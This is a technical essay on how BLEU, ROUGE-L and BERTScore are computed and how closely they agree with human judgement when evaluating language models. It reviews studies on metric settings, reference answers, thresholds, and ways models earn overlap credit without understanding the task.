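BLEU pools the references and credits each n-gram up to the largest number of times it occurs in any one of them. For the brevity penalty, it uses the reference closest in length to the answer. An answer can therefore get credit for matching one phrase in one reference and the next phrase in another. This is usually a strength, since a good translation often matches different references at different points. But it can also credit nonsense. Every word of "I always invariably perpetually do" occurs in at least one of the three references, so its single-word precision is perfect. Its score is lowered only by the longer n-grams, since two of its four pairs match and none of its triples or runs of four do.

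Extra references raise BLEU too. On about 500 sentences, Papineni and colleagues found that the same human translator scored 0.26 against two references and 0.35 against four. They then tested single references by picking one of the four translations at random for each of 40 news stories, and the five systems ranked in the same order as with multiple references. They concluded that a large test set with single references may be enough if the references don't all come from the same translator.

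A set of proxy references usually breaks that condition because one model writes every answer. When several translators write the references, a system that shares one translator's habits scores higher on that translator's stories and lower on others. When a single model writes them all, a system that shares its habits gets the same gain on every prompt, so adding prompts doesn't reduce the gain.

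### Software and settings

Anyone who computes these metrics also has to choose how to prepare the text. A *tokenizer* splits the text into words. *Stemming* cuts words back to a common stem, so that "contradict" matches "contradicts". Some programs also remove *stopwords*, very frequent words such as "the" and "of".

These choices can change what an answer appears to mean. Many stopword lists include "not". Removing the words on such a list reduces both the false answer "The drug is not safe for pregnant women" and its reference to "drug safe pregnant women", so the answer gets a perfect score. Stemming would raise the score of "They contradict each other" against "B contradicts A" from 0 to 0.29. A tokenizer that splits only at spaces treats a whole Chinese sentence as one word, so any change brings the score to zero. Chang and colleagues suspect that their BLEU tokenizer handled equations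 and languages without spaces badly.

In *Rogue Scores*, Grusky (2023) reviewed 2,834 papers that reported ROUGE and found that 5% listed their settings. To measure how much the settings matter, he scored one simple summariser, which copies the first three sentences of a news article, under different configurations. The table shows the change in ROUGE-L, on the 0–100 scale, compared with the F1 from Lin's original program with its default settings.

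| Change of setting | Effect on ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Stemming switched on | +1.31 |
| Stopwords removed | −0.99 |
| Text not split into sentences | −11.17 |
| Text split at every full stop | −3.44 |
| Recall reported in place of F1 | +9.92 |

The top five systems on the same benchmark differed from one another by 0.53 on average, so nearly any of these settings could reverse a ranking if two papers chose differently. Sentence splitting has a large effect because the original program looks for matching subsequences sentence by sentence and combines them. Many later packages instead look for one subsequence through the whole text, which must also follow the order of the sentences. Chatbot answers often have several sentences, so "ROUGE-L" in a paper about them is ambiguous unless the paper specifies the version.

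Grusky then compared 17 later packages with the original program, answer by answer, on about 13,000 summaries. All but one had scoring errors. Some stemmed words wrongly, some implemented ROUGE-L wrongly, and a package from Microsoft computed a different kind of average:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1 + \beta^2) \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{recall} + \beta^2 \times \text{precision}}$$

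With $\beta = 1$ this is F1. The package used $\beta = 1.2$, which gives recall more weight. Grusky traced this value to a mix-up between two settings of the original program, one of which belongs to a different metric. The mistake raised scores in hundreds of papers, mostly on image captioning. To show how much a faulty package and carefully chosen settings can raise a score, he used them to score the three-sentence summariser. Its ROUGE-L rose from 36.58 to 73.89, when the best published system had 44.57.

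"Error" in this study means a departure from Lin's program, and the tests cover one dataset of English news. A faulty package can still be good enough for comparing candidates within one paper if it scores them all the same way. Differences between packages are most misleading when people compare scores from different papers, as distillation research routinely does when it copies a baseline from earlier work. The safe course is to rescore every candidate's answers with the same program, which is possible only if researchers publish the answers.

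### Calling an answer correct above a threshold

Some studies count an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score reaches a fixed threshold. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a critique of methods for detecting false answers, applies a threshold from earlier work, a ROUGE-L F1 of 0.3, to short factual questions and gives examples of the resulting errors.

Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference was "1813", which matches one of the answer's twelve words, so the F1 is 2/13, or 0.15, and the answer counts as wrong. Asked how many episodes a television season had, a model replied "23 episodes" when the reference was "24 episodes". One of the two words matches, so the F1 is 0.5, and the answer counts as correct.

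The formula for the ceiling implies that two texts cannot reach an F1 of 0.3, the cut-off, if one is more than about 5.7 times as long as the other. Against a one-word reference, a five-word answer containing that word scores 0.33 and passes, while a six-word answer scores 0.29 and fails. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that answers of more than 100 tokens always fell below the threshold, whether or not they were correct. This is expected, since a 100-word answer can reach 0.3 only if the reference has at least 18 words. The prompts asked for the briefest possible answer, but models often gave longer ones. On one set of search questions, a Mistral model's accuracy was 7.8% under the cut-off and 39.0% according to a judge model that read the same answers.

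Changing the threshold does not change the order in which the metric ranks the answers. A lower threshold would accept some of the wordy answers that were wrongly rejected, and a higher one would reject "23 episodes". But in the drug example the false answer scores 0.93 and the correct paraphrase scores 0, so any threshold that accepts the paraphrase also accepts the false answer.

### Comparing vectors instead of words

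Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, replaced exact word matches with degrees of similarity. A language model called BERT turns each token of both texts into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word and on the sentence around it. The metric then pairs every token with the most similar token in the other text, measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. With $\mathbf{x}$ for the vectors of the answer's tokens and $\mathbf{y}$ for those of the reference,

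$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{\mathbf{x} \in R} \max_{\mathbf{y} \in a} \cos(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y}) \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{\mathbf{y} \in a} \max_{\mathbf{x} \in R} \cos(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y})$$

and F1 combines the two as before. This helps with paraphrase: "consumers prefer imported cars" can earn credit against "people like foreign cars" although the two share only "cars". It probably does not solve the negation example. Each of the seven reference words has an almost identical partner in "The drug is not safe for pregnant women", so recall will be close to 1, and "not" is only one token in eight on the precision side. Even if "not" had no similarity to anything and the other words matched perfectly, the F1 would be 0.93, the same as ROUGE-L. The word "not" does alter the vectors of its neighbours, which should lower the score somewhat, but nothing in the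 matching rule treats a reversal of meaning as worse than a stray adjective. An optional setting that gives rare words more weight could even make things worse, since "not" is a common word.

Some studies also set a threshold on BERTScore. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) describes a rule that counts an answer as correct when its score reaches a chosen value. The objection to thresholds on ROUGE-L applies here too.

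Kuhn and colleagues used a more direct test of whether two answers mean the same thing. A second model reads the answers together with the question and decides whether each implies the other. The two count as equivalent only if both do. When the researchers checked 300 cases by hand, this test was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. "The drug is not safe for pregnant women" should fail it, because the sentence contradicts the reference. However, they designed the test to group a model's own answers, and it may be too strict for grading against a reference. "1813" doesn't imply that Jane Austen wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, so the longer answer that adds this fact would fail again, even though it is correct.

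## When overlap scores agree with human judgement

The drug-safety example shows that an overlap score can be badly wrong about a single answer, but not how often this happens on real prompts. To find out, researchers ask people to grade the same answers and measure how well their grades agree with the overlap scores. Published results range from almost perfect agreement to almost none.

### A correlation of 0.998

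ROUGE-L is accepted as a measure of instruction following in large part because of *SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS*, by Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), the collection behind the S-NI test set. It contains 1,616 language tasks, each with a written instruction. Wang and colleagues trained models on some of the tasks and tested them on others, which ranged from spotting contradictions to writing titles. They could score all of these test tasks with ROUGE-L.

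They then compared the score with human judgements. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, saw a model's answer beside the reference and chose the better one or declared a tie. The model earned a point whenever the worker found its answer at least as good as the reference. Each model's human score came from 600 answers, ten from each of 60 randomly chosen tasks, with one worker judging each answer. Across several systems, the correlation between the human score and ROUGE-L was 0.998.

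In an appendix, Wang and colleagues compared ROUGE-L with accuracy, the share of items a model got right. They did this only for classification tasks, where accuracy can be measured because the right answer is usually a short label. The correlation was 0.970. This is consistent with the label formula in the last section, which implies that the average score of a model that keeps to the allowed labels rises linearly with its accuracy.

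This is good evidence for using the metric as Wang and colleagues did, to rank systems of very different quality on a large and varied set of tasks. Most of those tasks have short answers. In six of the twelve test categories, including entailment and coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to), a program can check answers for an exact match. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the skew towards short answers and warn that ROUGE-L may not work for rewriting and error correction, where a model can score well by copying its input.

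### Close systems and single answers

A correlation this high depends partly on how far apart the systems are. Suppose a system's ROUGE-L score is its true quality plus an error that has nothing to do with quality. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality across the systems and $e$ is the standard deviation of the errors, the correlation between score and quality is

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + e^2}}$$

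The seven trained systems in the paper's English results have ROUGE-L scores of 30.2, 32.3, 45.0, 52.1, 57.1, 62.0 and 74.3, with a standard deviation of about 16. If the systems in the human comparison had a similar spread, a correlation of 0.998 implies an error of about one point. An error that small hardly matters when systems are ten points apart. But among systems whose true quality had a standard deviation of half a point, the same error would lower the correlation to 0.45.

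Distillation papers often compare systems with very close scores. In the results of Dhakal and colleagues, the student that surpassed its teacher did so by 0.20 points. If two systems truly differed by 0.20 points and each score had an independent error of one point, ROUGE-L would pick the better system about 56% of the time, barely better than chance. A student and its teacher may share some errors, which would cancel in the comparison, but a correlation over unrelated systems can't show how much. The human scores were also too imprecise to separate systems this close. The best model of Wang and colleagues matched or beat the reference on 77% of items, and with 600 judgements that percentage has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

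The correlation is even weaker evidence about single answers. Averaging over 600 answers divides independent errors by the square root of 600, or about 24, so an error of one point in the average is compatible with an error of about 24 points on each answer.

### How later papers cite the result

In *MiniLLM*, Gu and colleagues cite the 2022 paper as showing that ROUGE-L suits large-scale evaluation of instruction following. They also used ROUGE-L to choose their training settings, because they say it matches human preference better than validation loss (a measure of how well a model predicts held-out text). They cite the same paper for this claim, but its two checks compared ROUGE-L with human preference and with accuracy, not with validation loss.

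Many later papers on distillation make similar claims about ROUGE-L. *Direct Preference Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2024) and *What Should Feature Distillation Transfer in LLMs?* (2025) cite Wang and colleagues for the claim that the metric is suitable, and *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment* (2025) cites them for the claim that it is a good proxy for human preference. *Multi-Granularity Semantic Revision for Large Language Model Distillation* (2024) instead justifies the metric by saying that it captures the structure and content of sentences. *EGAD* (2026) also mentions sentence structure and calls the metric well suited to the job. ROUGE-L fails to capture content in the drug-safety example, which is a fair test of the claim that it does.

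Most of these papers apply ROUGE-L to the 80 Vicuna questions, which need long, open-ended answers and have reference answers written by ChatGPT. The 2022 tasks mostly had short answers, with references from existing datasets and human contributors. Distillation papers that do use the 2022 test set often use a different part of it. The main comparison in *MiniLLM* leaves out prompts with short references. This must exclude nearly all the classification tasks, where the case for ROUGE-L is strongest.

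The practice was still common in 2026. *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (2026) uses ROUGE-L as its main metric on all five sets, though it adds comparisons by a judge model. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) also follows Wang and colleagues, but more narrowly. It treats ROUGE-L as the standard score for multi-task benchmarks like theirs, which is much closer to what they tested.

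### Short and long answers

Doostmohammadi and colleagues used the same collection of tasks and looked at short and long answers separately. They chose 20 of the 119 English test tasks and took 15 prompts from each, 300 in all. They trained versions of three base models on English data, Swedish data or both, and tested each version in the languages it was trained on, which gave 12 configurations. Three bilingual raters marked each answer from 1 to 3 for correctness. The final grade was the mark given by at least two raters, or 2 if all three differed, which happened in 6.5% of cases.

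Instead of a correlation, they measured agreement by *pairwise accuracy*, which handles ties better. It takes every pair of answers within a task and asks whether the metric and the raters put the two in the same order:

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} + \text{pairs tied in both}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Two long answers seldom get exactly the same ROUGE-L score, so a pair counts as tied if its scores differ by less than a threshold, which Doostmohammadi and colleagues fitted at 0.061. Suppose the raters give three answers 3, 3 and 1, and the answers' ROUGE-L scores are 0.90, 0.86 and 0.20. The first two count as tied and both beat the third, as in the raters' scores, so pairwise accuracy is 1. If the second answer's ROUGE-L score had been 0.70, the first two would not have counted as tied, and pairwise accuracy would have been 2/3.

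| Metric | English, short | English, long | English, all | Swedish, short | Swedish, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| BERTScore | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.66 | – | – |
| GPT-4 with the reference | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 without the reference | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.57 |

On short English answers, ROUGE-L agrees with human judgement almost as well as GPT-4 does when given the reference answer, and far better than GPT-4 does without it. This is a strong result for a metric that takes almost no compute, especially since the 20 tasks include those where wrong labels still score 0.67.

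ROUGE-L's 0.48 on long answers is probably not much better than what a metric that never reads the answers would score. The raters' grades were tied for about 56% of English pairs, so a metric that called every pair a tie would score about 0.56 overall, though the share of ties among long answers alone may be different. No other method did well on long answers either. Doostmohammadi and colleagues found that on tasks such as writing a title, even GPT-4 marked good answers too harshly when they differed from the reference. The long-answer figures are also based on less data. The averages in the table are consistent only if about seven of the 20 tasks, or roughly 105 prompts, had long answers.

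The Swedish column shows that the advantage on short answers can easily shrink. Some models wrote *sannolikt* ("probable") where the label was *troligt* ("likely"), and ROUGE-L gives no credit for synonyms. GPT-4 with the reference performed no worse in Swedish.

The raters could see the reference answers while they marked. That probably made their grades more consistent, but it may also have led them to favour answers resembling the reference, which would make every reference-based metric look better than it is. The models were also fairly weak, with average correctness between 32 and 47 out of 100. ROUGE-L easily detects plainly wrong short answers, and stronger models would give fewer of them.

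### BLEU with references from strong models

Most of the references in the two studies so far came from people or from datasets that people made. Chang and colleagues tested proxy references directly. They sampled 900 pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, leaving out ties, and checked how often the user had voted for the reply with the higher BLEU score. Some reference models refused to answer certain prompts, which left 889 pairs.

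BLEU with five references agrees with the users on 74.2% of the 889 pairs, compared with 65.1% for always choosing the longer reply. Each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 9.1-point lead.

Chang and colleagues also compared BLEU with two *reward models*, which other researchers had trained on human votes to score answers without a reference. The model with 8 billion parameters reached 76.7%. The October 2025 version of the paper still gives two figures for the model with 27 billion, 75.6% in the introduction and 77.6% in the results section. BLEU is behind the larger model by 1.4 or 3.4 points, depending on which figure is used, and either gap is surprisingly small for a formula that only counts words.

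An agreement of 74.2% on single pairs is good enough to rank systems if the test has enough prompts. Suppose people prefer candidate A to candidate B on a share $p$ of prompts, and the metric picks the preferred answer on a share $a$ of them, whichever candidate wrote it. The metric then prefers A on a share

$$p' = \tfrac{1}{2} + (2a - 1)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With $a = 0.742$ and $p = 0.60$, $p'$ is about 0.55, so A is still ahead, but by only half as much. With 889 prompts, the metric would almost certainly rank the two candidates correctly. With 80 prompts, the size of VicunaEval, it would do so about four times in five. The formula assumes that the metric's errors don't favour either candidate, which would be false if one had learned the reference model's style.

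Agreement with human judgement depends heavily on the reference model. With a single reference, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o both gave more than 72% agreement. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, gave 60.9%, which is worse than always choosing the longer answer. Using five references instead of one good one added at most about two points. Agreement rose steadily as Chang and colleagues added references, but they started with Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3 and added Claude only as the fourth. Part of the rise may therefore come from better references rather than more of them.

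The strongest model isn't always the best at writing references. Gemini-2.5-Pro ranked first on Chatbot Arena at the time, ten places above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its references gave only 69.5% agreement. Chang and colleagues attributed this to its very long answers. Across reference models, agreement fell as the difference in length between references and replies grew (correlation −0.78).

Length may also help explain why BLEU agrees so well with human judgement. Claude's references were on average 1.6 times as long as the replies, so BLEU's brevity penalty applied to a typical reply. At that ratio, lengthening a reply by 20% raises its BLEU score by about 31% if its precision stays the same. The penalty therefore favours longer replies, which Chatbot Arena's users also prefer. Chang and colleagues found that neither the brevity penalty nor the precision part reached high agreement alone,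 so the wording matters too. One prompt was a request for the world population in 2000, in both Ukrainian and English. The higher-scoring reply matched the reference's language headings and its figure of 6.1 billion.

On a larger set of 18,219 pairs, with references by Claude, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. Chang and colleagues suspect that correct solutions written in different notation share too few words. The result for writing is more surprising, since writing prompts have the widest range of good answers. BLEU may do better there because users often choose between two replies, only one of which follows the instruction properly, and that reply probably shares more words with a good reference.

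### Training a model to raise its BLEU score

If BLEU scores better answers higher than worse ones, training a model to raise its BLEU score should improve the model. Chang and colleagues tried this on 5,000 difficult prompts. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and training made the answers with higher BLEU scores against a reference more likely. Other models were trained the same way, with the smaller reward model in place of BLEU. A third group had ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the references directly. The table gives the average score on four benchmarks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

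| Model | Before training | BLEU | Reward model | Fine-tuning, one pass | Fine-tuning, equal number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 | 40.0 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 32.2 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 33.2 | 32.1 |

Rewarding models with BLEU improved all three. As a control, Chang and colleagues tried random rewards on the Qwen models. These raised the larger model's score by only one point and made the smaller one worse, so the gains do come from information in the BLEU scores. However, ordinary fine-tuning for the same number of steps did better than BLEU on both Qwen models. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the references, which both methods use, and this makes the results weaker evidence that BLEU measures answer quality well.

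People wrote nearly half of the references in the pool these prompts came from. In a smaller experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, Chang and colleagues used only model-written references. Training with references from o4-mini raised the average to 42.9, compared with 42.4 for Claude and 41.9 for the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Gemini's references raised the average only to 34.6, barely above the starting point. They averaged 670 tokens, while the model in training could write at most 512.

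Two of the paper's co-authors also compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, without knowing which was which. One judged the BLEU-trained answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. Both figures include ties. The second annotator preferred the reward-model-trained answer in the remaining 47.5% of pairs, so if more than 5% of pairs were ties, this annotator preferred it more often than the BLEU-trained answer.

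### When the references change

An overlap metric might rank the same systems differently if it used a second, equally good set of human-written references. *References Matter* (2025) measures how much the rankings change, using three summarisation datasets with several human summaries of each document. The researchers drew one summary at random for each document, scored every system against those references and ranked the systems. They repeated this 100 times and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of system pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

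| Metric | SummEval (20 systems) | GUMSum (4 systems) | DUC2004 (4 systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| BLEU | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

BLEURT is a metric based on BERT and further trained on human ratings. On SummEval, a value of 0.62 for ROUGE-L means that two equally legitimate sets of references put about 19% of system pairs in opposite orders. For BLEU, the share is about 31%. The rankings hardly changed on DUC2004, where summaries were limited to 75 characters. *References Matter* suggests that the length limit explains this, which would fit the good results of Doostmohammadi and colleagues on short answers. The figures for GUMSum and DUC2004 are less certain because they cover only four systems.

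More references make the rankings steadier. On SummEval, ROUGE with the maximum rule needed between five and ten references to become as steady as BERTScore was with one. The average rule gives low scores to answers that match only one reference, but its rankings were steadier than the maximum rule's, particularly with more references. Steady rankings aren't necessarily accurate, though. A metric that ranked systems by length alone would be perfectly steady because it wouldn't use the references.

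All the references in this experiment came from people, so proxy references may behave differently. Drawing one human summary at random for each document mixes the habits of several writers, while a single reference model has the same habits throughout. Replacing that model with another could therefore change the ranking more than a random redraw does. Using several reference models should help, but perhaps less than using several people, because *References Matter* finds that summaries by different language models are more alike than summaries by different people. That may be another reason why four extra references added so little in the Chatbot Arena test.

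*References Matter* also compares the metrics with human ratings of individual summaries, and the correlations range from weak to none. They are lower for recent language models than for older systems, and extra references raised them only for the older systems. An overlap metric can catch a summary that misses the point of an article. If all four summaries are good, most of the differences in their scores come from wording, which is unlikely to show which one is best.

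### Preference and correctness

The human judgements in these studies measure different things. Doostmohammadi and colleagues asked whether an answer was correct, while Wang and colleagues asked whether it was at least as good as the reference. Chatbot Arena's users chose the reply they liked better. Because people often ask a chatbot things they don't already know, a confident, detailed but false reply can win their vote, and if BLEU agrees with that vote, the agreement counts as a success in the study.

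The summary ratings in *References Matter* show that even trained raters can rate a model's summaries highest for consistency, meaning agreement with the source, and still prefer other models' summaries. Three master's students in computational linguistics rated summaries by four language models and picked the best summary of each document. GPT-4o had the highest consistency rating, but the raters chose its summaries as best least often. It also had the lowest ratings for coherence and relevance. The differences are small, but a metric that matched the raters' choices perfectly would have ranked GPT-4o last.

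Chang and colleagues checked facts separately, on long answers from their trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B. An automatic tool split each answer into claims and looked for support for each one in web search results. The BLEU-trained version did better than the other two trained versions on two sets of questions and about as well as the reward-model version on a third. This suggests that matching good references can reward accuracy as well as style. But the tool checks only whether the claims in an answer are true, and an answer made up entirely of true claims can still fail to address the question.

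### Conditions that favour overlap

Overlap scores are most defensible for ranking whole systems that differ by a clear margin, on prompts with short or tightly constrained answers. Longer answers should be scored against several references that come from strong models and are about as long as the systems' answers. Using many prompts can make up for weak agreement on single answers, but only if the metric's errors don't favour one of the systems. A good match with human votes supports claims about what people like, but correctness has to be checked separately.

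VicunaEval, as distillation papers use it, meets few of these conditions. Its 80 prompts are open-ended, the answers are long, each prompt has only one ChatGPT reference, and the candidates often score within a point of one another. The classification tasks in S-NI fit the conditions much better. On short English answers, ROUGE-L is nearly as reliable as GPT-4 with the reference, and for fixed labels an exact-match check may do just as well.

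## How a model can score well without grasping the task

ROUGE-L agrees best with human judgement on tasks with fixed labels, but a model can answer with an allowed label without identifying which one applies. It can also increase overlap by copying from the prompt, using phrases that most answers contain, or writing an answer of the right length. In most of the studies below, people wrote or checked the references, so the references are probably right. If a poor answer scores well in one of these studies, the likely cause is the metric or the test design.

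### Valid labels and lucky guesses

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, compared trained models with random guessing to find out how much of a score comes from knowing only the allowed answers. They used the English tasks of S-NI and a T5 model with 770 million parameters. Before instruction training, the model gave an allowed label on 27% of classification items and the right label on 12.8%. After training with a single example per task, it gave an allowed label on 97% and the right one on 43%.

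Nearly all of the early gain could have come from learning which words to choose between, because a program that picked an allowed label at random was right 42.6% of the time. A random guess among $k$ labels is right with probability $1/k$, so most of the tasks must have only two or three labels. With 200 examples per task the model reached 52%, about nine points better than guessing, so further training taught it something beyond the list of allowed labels.

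Guessing also changes how two models compare. Wang and colleagues found that their model, Tk-Instruct, scored far higher than T0, an earlier model trained on fewer tasks. Kung and Peng then restricted each model's output on classification items to the allowed labels and scored both again.

| Model | Allowed label given (%) | Classification, exact match (%) | Generative tasks, ROUGE-L | All tasks, ROUGE-L |
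|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 100 | 42.7 | – | – |
| T0 | 64.6 | 34.0 | 27.4 | 32.3 |
| T0, restricted to labels | 100 | 51.3 | 27.4 | 40.7 |
| Tk-Instruct | 96.2 | 44.3 | 42.2 | 45.3 |
| Tk-Instruct, restricted to labels | 100 | 47.1 | 42.2 | 45.9 |

Without the restriction to valid labels, T0 does worse than random guessing on classification, but with it T0 beats guessing and Tk-Instruct. T0 was apparently better than Tk-Instruct at choosing the right label but worse at writing it in the expected form. On the overall ROUGE-L score, the restriction cuts Tk-Instruct's lead from 13.1 points to 5.2. The rest of the lead comes from generative tasks, where the answer is free text and the restriction has no effect.

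A model deserves some credit for keeping to the allowed labels, because that is part of following an instruction. But the overall score combines this credit with credit for choosing the correct label, and a model can be much better at one than the other. Both of these models are old and weak by 2026 standards, but the guessing rate depends on the tasks, not the model, so any candidate that scores near 43% on these items has shown little more than that it knows the labels.

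### Training on instructions without their meaning

The same paper's main experiment tests what models learn from instructions. An S-NI instruction contains a definition of the task and some worked examples. Kung and Peng trained some models on stripped definitions, which were just a list of the labels for classification tasks ("Label: 1. Label: 2.") and empty for generative tasks. They trained other models on examples with the right format but wrong answers.

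The untuned model had a ROUGE-L of about 22. Models trained on altered instructions, with either stripped definitions or wrong examples, still reached about 46. Those trained on stripped definitions did almost as well as those trained on the full text, whether they saw 10 or 800 items per task. Wrong examples made almost no difference with up to 50 items per task, but at 200 the models trained on correct examples were slightly ahead.

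This is strong evidence that a model's ROUGE-L score can rise a lot without the model learning from the wording of the definitions, but weaker evidence that the models had not grasped the tasks. In the experiment with stripped definitions, each prompt still included two worked examples, and people can often work out a task from examples alone. The models trained on wrong examples received correct ones during testing. When Kung and Peng put wrong examples in the test prompts as well, scores fell for every model, so the models were using the examples in the prompts. The drop was mostly on analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?", where the answer is "bottle".

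Wang and colleagues had already measured what the parts of an instruction contribute, using a T5 model with 3 billion parameters. A model that received only a short code naming the dataset and the type of task had a ROUGE-L of 21.2. The score was 45.0 with the definition alone, 49.3 with two examples alone, and 54.3 with both. So the definition helps, but much less once the model has examples. Kung and Peng argue that the definition's benefit in training comes entirely from telling the model what the possible outputs are.

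One task in the study shows how ROUGE-L can give credit for a frequently mentioned label. The model has to decide what a number in a sentence refers to. If the number refers to something in the text, the answer is "REFERENCE" followed by that thing, as in "REFERENCE phone number". This was the right type of answer for 94% of the items, and neither the model trained on full definitions nor the one trained on stripped definitions got any of these items exactly right. But the full definition mentions "reference" eight times, and the model trained on full definitions predicted that label 55% of the time, compared with 4% for the other model, and its ROUGE-L on the task was 33.8 points higher.

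The formula can account for nearly all of that difference. "REFERENCE" alone scores 2/3 against a two-word answer that begins with it. The label is the right type for 94% of these items, so giving it 51 percentage points more often would add about 32 points if most of the answers have two words. The two models do equally badly on these items by exact match.

The best evidence against a purely superficial reading comes from Alpaca, a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters trained on answers from an OpenAI model. Kung and Peng tested it on S-NI without further training, giving it one example per task and either the full or the stripped definition. On generative tasks, where the stripped definition is empty, its ROUGE-L fell by 9.6 points, from 44.4 to 34.8, so Alpaca must have been using the definition. On classification tasks, where the stripped definition still listed the labels, accuracy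 fell by only 3.4 points.

Alpaca kept 78% of its generative score without any definition. Some of that is probably legitimate, since the example also conveys the task. When the researchers trained LLaMA and Alpaca on S-NI itself, using stripped definitions instead of full ones lowered scores by only about 3 points on either kind of task. They tested no model above 7 billion parameters, and they note that a model may have learned to understand instructions before this kind of training began. If a model's score drops when the definition is removed, the model was using it, but if the score holds, the model may have either ignored the definition or not needed it.

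### Copying from the prompt

Wang and colleagues also scored two procedures that use no language model. One repeats the answer from a randomly chosen example in the prompt, and the other repeats the input.

| Method | English tasks, ROUGE-L | Other languages, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the input | 14.2 | 5.4 |
| Repeat an example's answer | 28.5 | 50.3 |
| T0 (11B) | 32.3 | – |
| GPT-3 (175B) | 45.0 | 51.3 |
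| InstructGPT (175B) | 52.1 | 52.8 |
| Best model trained on the collection | 62.0 | 66.1 |

In English, T0 scores only 3.8 points higher than a procedure that ignores the question and repeats an example's answer. In the other languages, GPT-3 beats this procedure by one point and InstructGPT by 2.5. The procedure does well partly because it always produces a valid label, and because even wrong labels often share words with the right one. InstructGPT's score of 52.8 therefore doesn't show that it could do about half of the non-English tasks. InstructGPT may have lost points for correct answers in the wrong form, as T0 did, so the small gap doesn't mean that it was guessing, but its score alone can't rule that out.

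Repeating the input scores low on average because most tasks need an answer that looks nothing like the input. It scores higher on tasks such as grammar correction and question rewriting, especially when the input needs few changes. Suppose the input is "She go to school every day" and the reference is "She goes to school every day". A model that returns the input unchanged has corrected nothing, but it matches five of the six words in order and scores 0.83 on ROUGE-L. "Every day she goes to school" is correct but scores only 0.67, because ROUGE-L penalises the change of order.

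A model can also get partial credit by copying the answer options from the prompt. In *Concept-aware Data Construction Improves In-context Learning of Language Models*, Štefánik, Kadlčík and Sojka (2024) looked through the outputs of Tk-Instruct before choosing a metric. One prompt ended with the request to answer "in the form of yes or no", and the model replied "yes or no". Against the reference "yes", this reply has a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1, so its ROUGE-L F1 score is 0.5. It would score the same if the reference were "no".

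The researchers found this kind of copying in a large portion of the S-NI tasks they used, so they scored those tasks by exact match. They kept ROUGE-L for another collection, SuperGLUE, because Tk-Instruct tended to write "Yes it is" there when the reference was "Yes", and exact match would have rejected a correct answer. But "Yes it is" scores 0.5 on ROUGE-L, the same as "yes or no", which doesn't choose between them. The correct answer "No not at all" scores only 0.4 against "No". No ROUGE-L threshold can therefore accept all the correct answers here and reject "yes or no".

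### An unrelated answer about internet speeds

A paragraph-length answer can get a competitive score without being on the right subject. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) built a system for ELI5, a dataset of questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The system looks up passages in Wikipedia and writes an answer based on them. It took first place on the public leaderboard, which used ROUGE-L to measure answer quality, and the researchers then investigated why.

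One question was about shielding electronics. The table gives the ROUGE-L of four answers to it, on the 0–100 scale.

| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| An answer to an unrelated question, about fast and slow internet lanes | 19.4 |
| The system's answer, written with the passages it had looked up | 19.0 |
| A person's answer to the question | 18.6 |
| The system's answer, written with random passages | 24.8 |

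The highest score went to an answer that keeps returning to how expensive the protection is. The human answer, which gives specific advice on sealing a metal container, came last. (Its score must come from a comparison with other people's answers, since it would match itself perfectly.)

A random answer from the training data, or the question repeated several times, gets a higher ROUGE-L score than RAG, a well-known system that scored 14.1 on the leaderboard. Any two long English texts share many common words, such as "the", "is" and "to". ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words, so these common words can form a long common subsequence. If both texts have 200 words, a score of 19.4 requires only about 39 words in the same order. Krishna and colleagues also found that longer outputs score higher on this dataset.

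People were much better than ROUGE-L at distinguishing the system's answers from human-written ones. In 203 comparisons, raters preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's answer 14%, with the rest ties, but the system's answers had the higher average ROUGE-L.

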